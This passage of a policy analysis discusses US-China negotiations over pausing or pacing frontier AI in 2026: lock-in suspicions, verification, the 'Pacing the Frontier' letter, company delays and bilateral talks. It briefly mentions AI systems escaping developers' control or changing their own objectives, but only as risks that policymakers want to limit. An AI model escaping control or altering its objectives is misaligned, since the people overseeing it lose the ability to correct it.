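Other leading Republicans made the same argument. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium on AI would mean giving up the edge over China, as Qi reported. President Trump gave the same reason for rejecting a slowdown, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Neither statement distinguishes between an American pause and a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten's dialogue mocks this confusion through an opponent of a pause who keeps attacking the idea that America should stop alone, although the supporter never proposes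 it.

### What Chinese officials and experts suspect

Chinese experts quoted in state media think American calls for restraint are meant to protect a shrinking lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that companies which find it harder to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that none would do so themselves. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

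Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, describes a broader version of this suspicion. Some Chinese observers believe the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. The events of 2026 only partly fit this pattern, because the American government opened talks while keeping its export controls.

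Geopolitechs also gives a reason why a sincere concern for safety could look like an attempt at lock-in. If American regulators review powerful models before release, American companies launch them later, and Chinese models catch up. The American government then has a motive to ask China for similar reviews, whether or not it also fears the models. Chinese negotiators can't easily tell whether safety or competition is the stronger motive.

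Inspection is another obstacle. To check a model thoroughly, inspectors might need to see its training data, its code and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some Chinese experts fear that this access could be used to spy on Chinese companies, but promises would be hard to enforce without inspection. China would also have to trust later American governments, because it would give up its chance to close the gap from the start, and a new president or Congress might abandon the agreement before China had got much in return.

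Chinese officials acknowledge that AI is dangerous. In September, the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). China also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, as Hajdari notes, but the declaration didn't limit training. Two days after Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

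The terms of a freeze may matter to China as much as the idea of one. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as central to its sovereignty. His comment leaves open whether China would consider a pause it had helped design.

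### Whether the follower gains from limits

American critics of arms control disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg argue that it strongly prefers international limits because it is behind in models and in the hardware to run them, and limits would slow everyone else down while it tried to speed up. McGuire, who led AI and China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks that China believes it can close an eight-month gap and won't accept serious limits on its ability to do so. He writes that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

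China's response to the American proposals since September supports McGuire. A government that saw a slowdown as a chance to catch up would probably have welcomed the idea, at least in public. Dodge and Hochberg also assume that American companies would obey a treaty because courts enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They are therefore describing a freeze that only American companies would observe.

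The risk of cheating is a serious objection to a freeze, and McGuire also thinks that an agreement would be impossible to verify at present. To catch up, a Chinese laboratory would only have to repeat in secret what American laboratories had done three to eight months earlier. But this would take many chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to detect than a change in software. How far the leader could rely on a freeze therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can find large computing centres.

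The supporter of a pause in Astral Codex Ten expects China to be more willing than the United States, since China is losing the race. This makes sense if Chinese leaders expect to fall further behind, but their public statements sound more like they expect to catch up, which would give them good reason to refuse. McGuire wants to change their expectations by tightening export controls to extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then accept even modest limits on American AI as a good deal.

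One difficulty with that strategy is that an American government with a two-year lead that was still growing would see less reason to stop. In the worked example, the leader loses from a freeze if its advantage in quality would have grown, and the follower loses if it would have caught up. If each government is optimistic about its own companies, both will expect to lose from a freeze and refuse it. Either refusal could be sincere, even though the two governments can't both be right about how the gap would change.

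An agreement becomes more likely if both governments are pessimistic, or if they fear the technology more than they fear each other. McGuire notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He considers it irresponsible to wait for a similar shock from AI.

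### Two doubts about locking in a lead

Diana Choyleva claims that any binding rule would lock in someone's lead. This explains why both countries might refuse one, but the claim is too general. A strict standstill would keep American models ahead, while a common ceiling could remove that lead without giving China a permanent one. China might then gain from its factories or from faster adoption, but the rule wouldn't prevent American firms from catching up in either area.

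Her analysis is stronger on why the two governments value different leads. In her account, America is betting on a breakthrough, and China expects many small improvements in factories, logistics and clinics to add up to more. Each country would therefore most want to stop the other from gaining the advantage it considers decisive. American negotiators might think it fair to freeze both countries' models, but the freeze could look one-sided in China if it stopped the gap from closing. Americans could also find it one-sided because it left Chinese factories free to expand.

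Rhodium Group doubts that the United States can lock in its lead, and describes the belief that chips, cloud computing and frontier models will secure lasting American dominance as hubris. Its report divides AI technology into eight layers and scores countries from 0 to 4 according to their market shares. The layers range from raw materials and energy to devices and applications, and models are only one of them. China has clear weaknesses, but Rhodium Group considers it the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in all eight. American strength in chips depends on suppliers in Asia and Europe.

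Rhodium Group's argument is about open competition, in which China keeps improving its models and everything else. An agreed freeze on training would stop progress only in the model layer. It could preserve the American lead in models for longer than competition would, but competition would continue in the other seven layers. Rhodium Group also sees a limit for China, whose manufacturers need foreign customers. If rich countries kept Chinese connected devices out of their networks, much of that manufacturing capacity could stand idle. A freeze would not settle whether they do so.

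### The pacing letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asked for less than a freeze. Its signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't specify how pacing would work. They warned that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them. According to the Center for American Progress, the number of signatories later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

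The word "automated" affects who would gain. If the leader's models are speeding up its own research, a limit on automated development would mainly slow a process that might otherwise widen its lead. This is the case in the second row of the table, where a slowdown helps the follower. The letter is therefore hard to see as simply a plan to preserve American dominance. In September, Amodei proposed stricter controls on chip exports and action against the copying of American models alongside pacing. Those two measures give Chinese suspicion a better basis, because they would slow China whether or not American companies slowed down.

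The newsletter The AI Daily Brief listed the criticisms of the letter. Some critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, and others called the signatories naive about China. A third group asked why the companies wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic answered that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree.

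Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed down a little on their own. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Amodei disclosed in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic used the time to clean up training data, protect the model's weights and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote the same day that his company had also slowed internal development, "at a real competitive cost".

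This is some evidence against Ma's prediction that no company would slow down, though outsiders have only the companies' word for it. If every American laboratory lost the same six weeks while Chinese developers kept up their pace, the delay would use up between about a sixth and almost half of America's three-to-eight-month lead.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities. If only American companies had to wait, the American lead in public models would shrink by two or three months. The delay would matter less inside the laboratories, because they could still use the new models in their own research. The American public and American firms that want to adopt new AI would therefore lose more of the lead than the laboratories would.

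### The September talks

The Trump administration rejected pacing but agreed to talk to China about the risks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, planned to discuss AI, trade and rare earths over several hours of meetings in New York on the weekend before President Xi's visit to Washington, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Bessent said the talks would cover both open-weight and closed models, and that he wanted to avoid shared risks and a split between the two countries' systems.

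Putting AI and rare earths in the same talks could help the negotiators, because each country controls something the other needs. But it could also make an AI agreement less stable. If China accepted limits on training in return for easier access to chips, a later dispute about chips could end the limits too. McGuire would keep export controls out of any AI safety talks for a related reason. At the only previous official dialogue, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to explain the risks, and by his account the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the controls.

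Before the meetings, the Center for American Progress recommended five results:

- an emergency channel for AI safety problems
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a commitment to publish research on how to control AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a further round of talks in November, according to the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). This agreement is close to the first proposal and part of the third. Xie also said the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together, which goes further than anything his government has accepted in practice.

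In November, Bessent described a dialogue in which the United States and China would compare how they test advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that he made no commitment to slow down. Trump said in the same period that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as regulation didn't leave America in "a deep second position" behind China.

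Such measures have little effect on who is ahead. A warning about a model that has escaped its developers' control doesn't help the other country train a better one, and methods for testing models are much less valuable to a competitor than methods for training them. This may be why the governments could agree on them. But a limit on training would help one country or the other under almost any assumption about the future of the gap.

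Prominent Chinese scientists have proposed narrower limits. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". But Faisal reports that Gao would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with new technology.

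Gao's exception overlaps with the American employees' concern about AI that develops AI, so it may be a better starting point for an agreement than a general slowdown. Developers could also keep improving ordinary models, so China would have less reason to see the limit as a way of keeping it in second place. But it is hard to know which systems to restrict. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that even the leading developers may not foresee when a model will break through the limits placed on it.
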